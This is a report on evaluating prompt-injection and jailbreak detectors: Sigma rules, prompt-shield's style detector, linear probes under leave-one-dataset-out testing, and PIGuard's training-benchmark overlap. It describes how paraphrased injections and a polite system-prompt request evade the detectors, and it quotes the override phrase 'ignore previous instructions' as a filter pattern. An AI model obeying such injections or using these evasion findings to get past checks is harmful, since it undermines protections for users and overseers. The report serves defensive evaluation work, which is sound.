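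AdvBench was a held-out set when the original rules scored zero on it, but not when the rewritten rules scored 31. Maiorano had studied the failures, quoted one prompt about identity theft and one about malware, and then added both terms to the template. The second score therefore partly measures how well the revision fixed known failures. Maiorano still calls AdvBench held-out and says the template's author never saw it, which is true only for the original rules. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so Maiorano could easily have drawn a fresh sample. That would have shown whether the new terms fitted only the 50 prompts already tested or the whole set, although a test of harmful requests in general would still have needed another source.

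The bias from this reuse may be small, because the new terms are ordinary words for crime and someone who had never read AdvBench might well have listed most of them. A second public set, HarmBench, is a partial check, since its failures did not prompt the rewrite. In the live system, the rules flagged 7 of 50 HarmBench prompts (14%, with an interval of roughly 7% to 26%), compared with 30% for AdvBench. The interval for the 16-point difference runs from about 0 to 32 points. Maiorano attributes the lower rate to HarmBench's wider range of subjects, such as chemical synthesis and harassment, which the new terms don't cover. The reuse of AdvBench could also account for part of the difference, and these two tests can't separate the causes.

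The false positives make the 14% look weaker. Maiorano's 26 harmless prompts were about subjects likely to confuse the rules, including a question about how phishing works from someone who wants to train employees. The live system flagged two of them, or 7.7%, with an interval of about 2% to 24%. That interval overlaps with the HarmBench one, so the rules may barely distinguish harmful requests from harmless discussion of the same subjects. Ordinary traffic would contain fewer such prompts, so the false-positive rate in use should be lower.

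The live results also show how little the rules vary. Three LLM01 rules ran on AdvBench and together produced 45 matches on 15 prompts, so each rule matched the same 15. All three came from one template and were in effect a single rule.

### A style detector and the benchmark built for it

The second project is prompt-shield, a free library for detecting prompt injections. Most of its detectors are sets of text patterns, but *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) adds others based on ideas from outside computer security. One borrows from forensic linguistics. If an attacker hides an instruction in someone else's email, the email has two authors, and their styles may differ.

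The detector divides a document into overlapping windows of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), each starting 25 tokens after the last. For every window it measures nine features, such as average sentence length, the share of capital letters and the share of imperative verbs. It scales these so that they add up to one, which gives the window a profile. It then compares the profiles *P* and *Q* of neighbouring windows by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

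JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

KL(*P* ‖ *M*) is the sum of *p_i* log(*p_i* / *m_i*) over the features. The divergence is zero for identical profiles and grows as they differ more. The detector flags a document if its largest divergence exceeds a threshold. Munirathinam's threshold was 0.06. In an invented example with only two features, a rise in capitals from 10% to 40% of the profile gives a divergence of about 0.09 with base-2 logarithms, while a rise from 10% to 15% gives 0.004.

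Munirathinam knew what the detector measures when building the benchmark of 80 documents. Thirty contained an attack, made by combining six kinds of document with five kinds of payload, such as commands in capitals and demands for an administrator's password. With the style detector switched on, prompt-shield caught all 30 attacks and flagged none of the 50 harmless documents, for an F1 of 1.000.

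For the July 2026 revision of the paper, Munirathinam tested the detector alone on 50 new documents, including emails, meeting notes and wiki pages. Thirty contained an attack, paraphrased to match the surrounding text. The detector caught none of them, so its F1 was 0.000.

The threshold failed because it suited attacks that looked very different from ordinary business prose. One of the new payloads is a polite request for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) so that an auditor can check the configuration. Such a lower-case sentence takes up perhaps a quarter of a window and barely changes the window's profile. The detector flagged two clean wiki pages, where a bulleted list was followed by prose. A lower threshold would not have solved the problem, because both pages had a higher maximum divergence than any of the 30 attack documents.

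The drop from 1.000 to 0.000 overstates what Munirathinam measured, because the two scores belong to different systems. The 1.000 is for the style detector and the pattern pack combined, and the pattern pack alone had already caught 24 of the 30 attacks. The style detector may have caught as few as six by itself. When introducing the new result, Munirathinam describes the 1.000 as the style detector's score in isolation, which contradicts the paper's results table.

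Prompt-shield's combined system, made up of the patterns, the style detector and a third detector that compares word sequences, can be compared directly across the two benchmarks. It caught all 30 attacks on the first and 22 of 30 on the second (73%, with an interval of roughly 56% to 86%). The false-positive rate rose from 0% to 10%, and F1 fell from 1.000 to 0.815.

The other detectors made up for the failure of one, which Munirathinam presents as evidence for combining detectors. But the style detector contributed no catches, and the system's two false alarms were probably the two wiki pages. Without the style detector, F1 would probably have been slightly higher, at about 0.85. Other attacks can defeat the sequence detector too. In a separate test, its detections fell from 19 of 20 to 0 of 20 when the wording avoided its vocabulary.

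The new benchmark is not independent either, because Munirathinam states that the same project generated all 50 documents from templates. He says that nobody built them with knowledge of the style detector's threshold, but also that the paraphrases were meant to differ from the capitalised commands used to tune the detector. The first benchmark favoured the style detector and the second worked against it, so its detection rate on real attacks probably lies between the two results.

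The 30 attacks also come from only eight templates, which limits their variety. They are divided into five families of six attacks each, so at least two families must rely on a single template. The combined system caught every attack in the families for data theft, changing the model's role and misusing tools. It caught three of six attempts to override instructions and one of six attempts to extract the system prompt.

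### The pattern pack on other people's attacks

Munirathinam also ran the pattern pack alone on three sources that had played no part in its design: attack templates from a 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues; prompts from Garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses; and InjecAgent, a benchmark of malicious text in the output of tools that AI agents use.

| Source of attacks | Caught | Detection rate |
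|---|---|---|
| Munirathinam's first benchmark | 24 of 30 | 80.0% |
| Liu and colleagues' templates | 128 of 200 | 64.0% |
| Garak | 3,294 of 5,968 | 55.2% |
| InjecAgent | 1,796 of 2,108 | 85.2% |

The patterns did better on InjecAgent than on the author's own benchmark, so an outside source doesn't always lower the score. The breakdown on prompt-shield's project page, *Self-learning prompt injection detection engine for LLM applications*, helps explain the differences. On InjecAgent, the patterns caught all 1,088 attempts to steal data, whose web addresses and account details are easy to match. They caught only 198 of 510 attempts (38.8%) to cause direct harm. InjecAgent also has a version of those 510 attempts that begins with an explicit order to override earlier instructions. The patterns caught all of these, so adding familiar wording raised the detection rate by 61 points.

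Attacks and filters can share wording even when they are written independently, because the people who write them all know phrases like "ignore previous instructions". Any filter that matches such phrases will score high on a benchmark full of them. In Munirathinam's other tests, the pattern pack caught 978 of 1,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public collection dominated by explicit override commands, but 1 of 60 from a set of mostly paraphrased attacks published by the company deepset.

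Munirathinam concludes from the three outside sources that pattern matching reaches a ceiling of 35% to 45% on attacks without telltale phrases, but the evidence for a fixed ceiling is weak. For three of Liu and colleagues' five techniques, the patterns caught exactly 16 of 40 attacks. Each group of 40 combined eight harmless prompts with five payloads, so the patterns would catch 16 if they recognised two of the payloads every time. On comparable Garak attacks, the rates ranged from 12% to 75%. Garak's overall score also includes 512 prompts designed to draw out toxic text, which an injection filter isn't meant to catch. Without them, the score would be 60.4%.

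The project's page also compares two products on each other's attacks, as Mutz and colleagues wanted for intrusion detection. It reports results for prompt-shield, including a trained classifier as well as its patterns, and for a classifier from deepset.

| Attacks from | prompt-shield | deepset's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| prompt-shield's own set | 92.3% | 87.2% |
| deepset's set | 36.7% | 98.3% |

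Each product wins on its own side's attacks. The page describes prompt-shield's set as 54 real-world attacks plus 15 harmless prompts, but the percentages fit 39 attacks and 15 harmless prompts, 54 in total. The attack categories the page names, such as multilingual and encoded prompts, correspond to detectors in prompt-shield.

Part of prompt-shield's 56-point fall may be due to harder attacks. Two classifiers from other companies, ProtectAI and Meta, also did worse on deepset's set, by 12 and 15 points. If they did worse because deepset's attacks are harder in general, that leaves about 41 to 44 points of prompt-shield's fall unexplained. This estimate is rough because it is based on 39 and 60 attacks, and the other classifiers may have had their own advantages on either set. Deepset's classifier has high detection rates, but it also flagged 242 of 339 harmless prompts containing words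 typical of attacks, while prompt-shield flagged 3.

### What the authors disclosed

In the Sigma study, Maiorano clearly labels the original check's seven-out-of-seven result as self-referential beside the figures and leaves it out of the summary, which instead reports live results of 30% on AdvBench, 14% on HarmBench and 7.7% false positives. The disclosure about the rewrite is weaker. Maiorano says that the zero on AdvBench prompted the new template, but still calls the later scores "held-out". Someone who read only the summary would take the 30% for a result on unseen data.

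Munirathinam warned that the first benchmark was not properly held out, then tested the concern and reported the collapse in the paper's summary. Several paragraphs earlier, the same summary still lists the style detector's 11-point gain in F1 on that benchmark. On the project's page, the 92.3% from prompt-shield's own attack set is in a table near the top, while the 36.7% from deepset's set is much further down.

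## Eighteen prompt datasets, each held out in turn

Prompt-shield may have scored low on deepset's attacks partly because they were harder, since the comparison ran one detector on two different sets of prompts. Leave-one-dataset-out testing keeps the difficulty of the attacks roughly constant by comparing two versions of a detector on the same dataset. Only one version has trained on other prompts from that dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) ran this test on 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts.

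Researchers already knew that detectors do much better on some datasets than on others. In *Attack Atlas*, Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) ran five detectors on twelve sets of attacks. One was Llama Guard 2, a guard model, which is a language model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. It caught 98% of the openly harmful requests in one set but 3% of the jailbreaks in another. This spread doesn't measure inflation, because the sets differ in the kind of attack as well as in how familiar they are. The results for BERT, a small language model the team fine-tuned on parts of ten of the sets, are more informative. BERT caught an average of 90% of the other attacks from those ten sets, and 71% and 94% of the attacks in two sets it had not trained on. The team also found that prompts within a dataset are much more alike than prompts from different datasets.

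### The probe and the tests

Fomin's detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal state. As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The main model in the study, Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each. Fomin used the last layer's activations at the final token of the user's message, by which point the model has processed the whole prompt. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

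P(attack) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training changes only *w* and *b*, so training a new probe takes little compute.

The collection has about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. It includes direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, emails with planted instructions, and ordinary emails from the energy company Enron. Fomin merged the smallest dataset, Gandalf, into the larger Mosscap dataset because both consist of attempts to extract a password. That left 17 datasets to hold out.

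The usual test is five-fold cross-validation. A researcher shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Each test part contains prompts from the same datasets as the training parts, as do the official test splits that some publishers set aside.

For leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin trained a probe on 16 datasets, ran it on the seventeenth and recorded its scores. Fomin then put that dataset back, left out another and trained a new probe, until each dataset had been left out once. The result for dataset *D_i* is

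LODO_*i* = Metric(*f* trained on all datasets except *D_i*, tested on *D_i*)

where the metric can be accuracy, detection rate or AUC. A pooled result combines the predictions for all 17 datasets.

### How far the scores fell

The Llama probe had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test splits. With each dataset left out in turn, its pooled AUC was 0.912. Compared with cross-validation, the chance that a random harmless prompt outscores a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network lowered the AUC further, to 0.841, so the probe's simplicity doesn't explain the drop.

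Fomin repeated the comparison on Google's Gemma-3-27B and two small Qwen models from Alibaba. Across the four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. For the three added models, Fomin chose the layer with the best leave-one-dataset-out results. Because the held-out data influenced that choice, the true gaps may be slightly larger. Probes on a larger model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, were only slightly more accurate on held-out data than the main probe, at 83.0% compared with 81.8%.

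Part of the 8.4 points may come from pooling. The pooled AUC compares scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe scores everything low, the attacks it scores can rank below another probe's harmless prompts, even when both probes sort their own datasets well. David and Fomin (2026) warn in *Prompted to Discriminate* that such offsets make absolute scores less reliable than differences between methods.

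Accuracy by dataset avoids the pooling problem. Six datasets have official test splits, which allow a comparison.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy on official test split | Accuracy with dataset left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
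| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Mosscap contains only attacks, so accuracy on it is the detection rate. A company that trained a probe on Mosscap and tested it on Mosscap's official split would report catching 99.5% of password-extraction attempts. A probe not trained on Mosscap caught 79.4%. The Enron emails are all harmless, so the fall in accuracy there means the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. Training and testing on the same source can therefore hide false alarms as well as missed attacks.

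The gaps are approximate because the two accuracy columns use different prompts from each dataset. The official deepset split has only 116 prompts, so its 2.5-point gap is consistent with anything from a gain of about 6 points to a loss of about 11. Fomin flagged every prompt with a probability above 0.5, but the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the held-out datasets. Adjusting the threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy, but a team facing a new source of attacks would have no labelled prompts from that source to tune it with.

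AUC can also make a weak detector look strong. David and Fomin tested a Llama probe on nine held-out datasets that contain attacks, and its average AUC was about 0.90. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, it caught an average of 31% of the attacks, ranging from 5% for Mosscap to 78% for AdvBench. They give no same-source result at that threshold, so it is unknown how much same-source testing inflates the detection rate.

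### What the probe may have learned

Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. In those eleven, a probe can get the label right just by identifying the dataset. Every Mosscap prompt, for example, comes with the same system prompt, which tells the model to protect the password "LIGHTHOUSE". A probe could label all 10,000 or so correctly by detecting that text, without learning anything about how people try to extract passwords. Fomin calls a feature like this a dataset shortcut.

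Fomin trained another classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing and about 14% for always naming the largest dataset. This classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, few of them active at once and each ideally corresponding to one concept. On the raw activations that the main probe uses, accuracy was 89.1%.

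These results prove only that a shortcut was available. The datasets also differ in their subjects and types of attack, so even a classifier that understood every prompt perfectly could tell most of them apart. Fomin therefore looked at whether the attack classifier's weights depended on particular datasets. For feature *j*, let *w_j* be its weight after training on everything and *w_j*^(−*i*) its weight after training without dataset *i*. The retention of the feature is the lowest ratio across all the datasets:

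*r_j* = min over *i* of ( *w_j*^(−*i*) / *w_j* )

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 after training on all the datasets, 1.8 when Enron is held out, 0.3 when jayavibhav is held out, and about 2.0 when any other single dataset is held out. Its retention is 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15, so most of its weight depends on jayavibhav. If the weight became −0.4 without jayavibhav, retention would be −0.2, and the feature would count as evidence that a prompt is harmless.

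Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most important features on each model, 14 were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). The share ranged from 14% to 56% across the settings in Fomin's sensitivity checks. Some of the shortcuts, such as one that responds to Enron's email signatures, mainly identify a dataset. Others respond much more often to attacks than to harmless prompts, but only because of the particular mix of datasets.

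A feature can have low retention without being an artefact. Apart from the tiny Gandalf set, Mosscap is the only dataset devoted to password extraction. A feature that detects such attempts well could still lose its weight when Mosscap is held out, because it would do little to help classify the remaining data. Mosscap accounts for six of Llama's 14 shortcuts, more than any other dataset.

Removing the shortcuts did not reduce the problem either. When Fomin removed all 14 from the Llama classifier, its average AUC on held-out mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore treats the shortcuts as a sign that the classifier depends on particular datasets and does not claim that they cause the gap.

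Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *False Sense of Security* by editing the prompts. They trained each probe on one set of harmful questions and one set of ordinary instructions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from those two sets but caught only 0% to 43% of the attacks in AdvBench and HarmBench. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o make the attack prompts harmless while keeping their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Llama probe trained on AdvBench still flagged 79% of the altered AdvBench prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probe flagged only 4%.

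The probe was therefore responding largely to the form of the question. One dataset supplied all the harmful training prompts and another all the harmless ones, so form alone could largely separate them. Fomin's probes trained on 16 datasets and caught 43% of HarmBench and 91% of AdvBench when each was left out of training. The two studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that more varied training data reduces the loss.

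### Whether single-class datasets explain the gap

Datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts also show a gap, which counts against single-class datasets being the whole cause. Fomin reports a gap of 12.5 points for five of these mixed datasets together, with individual gaps from 3.4 to 22.2. Jayavibhav has the largest gap in the table, even though half of its prompts are harmless and recognising the dataset doesn't help predict the label. A benchmark with both kinds of prompt in every dataset could therefore still have this problem.

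Fomin left a sixth dataset, BIPIA, out of that average because 95% of its prompts are malicious, making it almost single-class. Including it raises the gap to 41.1 points, which is hard to reconcile with the main results. That figure implies a loss of about 90 points on BIPIA, but the main probe classified 63% of the held-out BIPIA prompts correctly, so it can't have lost more than 37. Probes on some earlier layers got only 7% to 14% right, and the 41.1 may come from one of those, so 12.5 is the safer figure.

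Even so, single-class datasets may contribute to the errors on mixed ones. The probe that Fomin tested on jayavibhav had trained on all eleven single-class datasets. If it had learned that a certain format always means an attack, it would misclassify harmless jayavibhav prompts in that format. Training only on mixed datasets would show how much the single-class ones contribute to the errors.

The single-class datasets also make some held-out scores hard to interpret. The probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's tool-output attacks without training on them. But InjecAgent contains no harmless examples, and none of the five harmless datasets consists of tool calls, so the probe might flag any prompt that contains tool output and this test would not reveal it. The score also depends on the model, since a probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of the same attacks.

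### Remedies that left most of the gap

Fomin tried seven ways to make the probe less dependent on individual datasets, six on Llama and one on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change in overall held-out result (points) |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
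| Weight them by the inverse of its square root | −0.5 |
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1, depending on the method |
| Switch off the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

No remedy came close to recovering the 8 or more points the probes had lost. The average changes were small, but results on some individual datasets rose or fell sharply. Removing the 16 directions raised the result on LLMail, a set of email injections, by 21 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect.

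The failure of this remedy suggests that the problem is hard to fix because much of what identifies a dataset also helps the probe identify attacks, so removing the dataset information also damages attack detection. The 16 directions held 9.2% of the probe's weight, measured by its norm, compared with the about 0.4% expected if they had nothing to do with detecting attacks.

David and Fomin had more success with a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify the input. The probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction, and the system then discards the instruction without having the model answer it. This raised the average held-out AUC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on a newer Gemma model and 0.6 on a newer Qwen model. Asking the model to choose between "malicious" and "benign" worked about as well as asking it to choose between "A" and "B", so the gain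 in AUC seems to come from the request to classify. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the meaningful labels were clearly better on Llama, where they raised average detection from 31% to about 51%. David and Fomin do not claim to have closed the gap between same-source and held-out results.

### Leaving out a dataset or a whole category

When Fomin left out AdvBench, HarmBench stayed in the training data. Both consist of harmful requests, so the test covered a familiar kind of attack from a new source. To test an unfamiliar kind, Fomin left out every dataset in a category at once. Overall accuracy fell by a further 2.6 points and pooled AUC by a further 2.8.

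| Category | Accuracy with one dataset left out | Accuracy with the whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (2 datasets) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (2) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections (3) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts (5) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Almost all of the extra loss on attacks was in harmful requests. AdvBench and HarmBench produce similar activations, so training on one helped the probe detect the other. A held-out dataset is not fully independent if the training data includes a similar one, even if the two share no prompts. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had exact duplicates in other datasets, all of them harmless. Holding out one dataset leaves copies of its prompts in the training data, so some held-out false-positive rates may be too low.

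The small loss on jailbreaks is weaker evidence that the probe can handle new kinds of attack. Jayavibhav and qualifire also contain jailbreaks, but Fomin placed both datasets in a separate mixed category, so the probe could still learn from their jailbreaks. For indirect injections, the average again hides a change on one dataset. Accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when the other two injection datasets were also held out, which suggests that the probe had learned something misleading from them.

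Leaving out one dataset shows whether a detector depends on the wording, format and labelling of that source. Leaving out a whole category also shows whether the detector can handle kinds of attack missing from its training, which is closer to the problem of a shared taxonomy. The result depends on how the researcher defines the categories. Leaving out a single dataset can also remove a kind of attack. No other dataset in the collection closely resembles Mosscap, so its 20-point loss reflects both an unfamiliar source and an unfamiliar kind of attack.

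A test that holds out categories of attack can still take its harmless prompts from the same sources as the training data. According to Fomin, TaskTracker, an earlier activation-based detector, reached an AUC above 0.99 on types of attack it had not trained on. But the harmless text in its training and test data came from the same sources, so the detector could have scored well partly by recognising that text.

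Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, include a leave-one-dataset-out test among the checks on each release of their detector. When they left out a dataset with a role-play structure, the detector scored well below the average on it. Their headline F1 of 97.4%, however, comes from five-fold cross-validation, in which the detector trains on part of every benchmark.

Both kinds of hold-out require retraining, which buyers of a finished detector usually can't do. If its developers have published the training data, buyers can still check it for overlap with the benchmark, as *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) does for one released detector.

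## A prompt-injection detector trained on half of its benchmark

That detector is PIGuard, a small open classifier that labels a text as an injection or as harmless. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced it under that name, which its developers later changed because of licensing issues. Its Hugging Face model page, *PIGuard*, shows 18,276 downloads in one month.

In November 2025 the company Mozilla.ai tested ten open detectors on emails and tables from BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in documents. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, it reported that PIGuard caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables. Mozilla.ai called the task out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the detectors' training data, and concluded that PIGuard was effective at it. Miller reported that PIGuard had ranked first in a university news item, *Model developed in Ning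 Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*.

But PIGuard's published training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. Zhuowen Liu, who did not work on PIGuard, found them while preparing *Passing the Test You Trained On* (October 2026), a comparison of fifteen detectors on BIPIA and on two benchmarks for AI agents.

### Tool outputs known to be harmless

An AI agent is a language model that can call software tools, such as an email search or a bank transfer. An injection can reach it through anything a tool returns, so some developers place a detector between the tools and the agent. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates office, banking, travel and Slack environments, with 97 user tasks and marked places where an attacker could plant text. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. It contains no attacks, so Liu added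 instructions from InjecAgent to τ-bench's product names, which a seller on a marketplace could write.

BIPIA has 250 attack strings for testers to insert into documents. The strings are officially split into a training half and a test half. Liu's main BIPIA test used only the test half, with 1,200 clean inputs and 2,435 attacked ones drawn from emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

Measuring false alarms requires tool outputs known to contain no attack. AgentDojo and τ-bench come with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model, in an environment without attacks, and recorded 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again and labelled every output that changed as attacked. An earlier attempt to label outputs by searching for the attack text failed because AgentDojo adds line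 breaks to long text. The search labelled every output containing one common attack as harmless, so correct detections of that attack would have counted as false alarms.

### Detection at a 1% false-positive rate

A false alarm on a single tool output can stop a whole task. AgentDojo's tasks involve 3.5 outputs on average, so a false-positive rate of 1% would stop at most about 3.5% of them. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the clean outputs, enough to stop 59.8% of the tasks. It gave the maximum score of 1.00 to an output that only confirmed a password update. False alarms are a common weakness of injection detectors, according to *PromptShield* (2025), which is unrelated to Munirathinam's prompt-shield. Liu therefore set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless inputs in a test, then counted the attacks the detector still caught.

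| PIGuard's results on | False positives, default threshold | Detection, default threshold | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, test half | 0.2% | 92.6% | 95.1% |
| AgentDojo, three attack templates | 20.0% | 73.1% | 2.1% |
| AgentDojo, five other templates | 20.0% | 80.7% | 7.9% |
| τ-bench | 11.0% | not reported | 52.7% |

The gap between BIPIA and AgentDojo's first three templates is 93 points at a 1% false-positive rate but about 20 points at the default threshold. PIGuard gives most of AgentDojo's attacks high scores, but it scores some harmless outputs just as high. A threshold high enough to let those outputs through also lets through nearly every attack. AUC, which covers all thresholds, falls from 0.99 to 0.83.

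The 2.1% also depends on very few harmless outputs. Each of the three templates changed 144 of AgentDojo's 339 outputs and left 195 as they were, so the 585 harmless outputs are the same 195 counted three times. With false alarms limited to 1%, a detector can wrongly flag only one of the 195. The published 95% interval, 0.0% to 4.4%, is probably too narrow because it treats the copies as separate outputs. Even so, PIGuard did far worse here than it did on BIPIA with the five other templates or on τ-bench, which has 1,533 harmless outputs.

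### Are the other attacks simply harder?

The other fourteen detectors' results are evidence against this explanation. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate, using AgentDojo's first three templates.

| Benchmark | PIGuard | Average of the other 14 | Others that did better here than on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 95.1% | 16.4% | – |
| AgentDojo | 2.1% | 37.9% | 11 of 14 |
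| τ-bench | 52.7% | 44.3% | 13 of 14 |

For most detectors, BIPIA was the hardest of the three benchmarks. PIGuard's lead on BIPIA was largest for attacks that ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. It caught 93% of these, while the next best detector, Meta's Prompt Guard 1, caught 39%. Such a request counts as an attack in BIPIA's categories, but all of AgentDojo's attacks ask for a consequential action, such as sending money. PIGuard had therefore learned from BIPIA's training half what counts as an attack in BIPIA. A buyer who cares only about consequential actions may not need a detector that also flags requests for harmless tasks.

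### The training data and the official split

Li and Liu disclosed their use of BIPIA in an appendix, which lists 558 clean and 558 attacked inputs from BIPIA's training half, about 1.5% of PIGuard's training data. They also tested PIGuard on BIPIA and got only 68.3%. In Liu's test, PIGuard caught 92.6% at the default threshold, so the threshold doesn't explain the gap. The two teams built their test inputs separately, which may account for the difference.

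Liu searched the training data for exact copies of BIPIA's text, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters.

| BIPIA attacks found in PIGuard's training data | From the training half | From the test half |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks written for text | 65 of 75 | none of 75 |
| Attacks written for code | 6 of 50 | none of 50 |

Among BIPIA's harmless documents, the search turned up 31% of the emails, 22% of the code contexts and 0.3% of the tables.

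The developers had followed the official split, but excluding the training attacks from the test lowered the score only slightly. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 97.9% of attacks from both halves and 95.1% of those from the test half alone. Liu explains that both halves come from the same generator and go into the same kinds of document. The split also separates only the attacks, not the documents, so PIGuard had already seen some of the test emails. Liu doesn't give a score that excludes those emails.

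Another developer found a similarly small loss after removing copied text. According to the model card for Jataayu, a detector hosted by FriendliAI, an early version had trained on data that overlapped its test suite by 41.8%. That version caught an average of 85.3% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, and a version rebuilt without the overlap caught 82.8%.

PIGuard also seems to have raised fewer false alarms in Liu's test because the documents were familiar. It flagged 0.2% of BIPIA's clean inputs there. Mozilla.ai took its harmless examples from the benign part of WildGuardMix, a separate dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, and its precision figures imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of them.

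### Memorised strings or familiar inputs

PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, in 111 short prompts that each pair an attack with a generic task sentence. The τ-bench test allows a more controlled comparison of seen and unseen attacks because all 62 appear in the same form, inside product names. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine.

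Liu concludes that detection depends on the form of the input, because having seen an attack's text did not help PIGuard find it in a new setting. The comparison is evidence that PIGuard does not simply recognise memorised strings wherever they occur. It is weaker evidence about BIPIA, where PIGuard had trained on whole documents and might have learned the strings, the documents or both.

Nine attacks are also too few to rule out a moderate benefit from memorising. The percentages imply that roughly 100 of the 584 attacked outputs carried an unseen attack. If these were 100 independent attacks, the 95% interval for the difference would run from a catch rate about 7 points higher for seen attacks to one 14 points higher for unseen attacks. But each attack appears in many outputs, and PIGuard may produce the same result every time. If it always catches or always misses a given attack, the unseen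 group amounts to five catches out of nine, and the interval for its catch rate runs from 27% to 81%. The nine may also be easier to catch than the other 53, since they aren't a random sample.

Shared wording could also have hidden a benefit. *InjecAgent* (2024) has an enhanced setting that puts the same fixed text before every attack. Liu used both this setting and the plain one. If half of the outputs contained the fixed text, a detector that responded only to that text would catch about 50% of both seen and unseen attacks. Reporting the two settings separately would show whether this happened.

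Retraining PIGuard provides stronger evidence that familiar data helps. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) covers injections that act at once and others that lie dormant until a condition is met. Before further training, PIGuard caught 24.0% of the immediate attacks and 47.1% of the dormant ones. After three passes through training data from the same benchmark, it caught 94.3% and 94.7%. F1 on the benchmark's test split rose from 0.52 to 0.94 after the first pass alone. The test inputs stayed the same, so the attacks' difficulty can't explain the gain. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of familiar strings from that of familiar form, because the new training data supplied both.

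A similar gap had already appeared with another kind of defence, BIPIA's own, which trains a language model to ignore planted instructions. In *StruQ* (2024), 7% of attacks from BIPIA's test set succeeded against a model trained this way, compared with 54% of attacks from StruQ's test set. *StruQ* promotes a rival defence and the second set of attacks is its own, so the comparison favours that defence.

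### Whether a ranking carries over

Buyers often need only to know which of two detectors is better, and inflated scores would do them no harm if every detector's score were inflated equally. Liu tested this with Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings that has nothing to do with τ-bench. For every pair of detectors, it asks whether both benchmarks put the same one ahead. If *C* pairs are in the same order and *D* pairs are in opposite orders, then without ties

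τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs.

| Rankings compared | Same order | Opposite order | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection on BIPIA and AgentDojo | 53 | 52 | 0.01 |
| Detection on AgentDojo and τ-bench | 67 | 38 | 0.28 |
| Detection on BIPIA and τ-bench | 69 | 36 | 0.31 |
| False positives on AgentDojo and τ-bench | 83 | 15 | 0.67 |

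The last row leaves out seven tied pairs, and its τ is corrected for ties. The better of two detectors on BIPIA is also the better one on AgentDojo about half the time. False-positive rates are much more consistent. In 85% of the untied pairs, the detector that raised fewer false alarms on AgentDojo also raised fewer on τ-bench.

With only fifteen detectors, two unrelated rankings would often produce a τ as far from zero as 0.3, so none of the three detection results is statistically significant. The results are also compatible with moderate agreement. Several of the detectors are versions of one product, which makes the effective sample even smaller.

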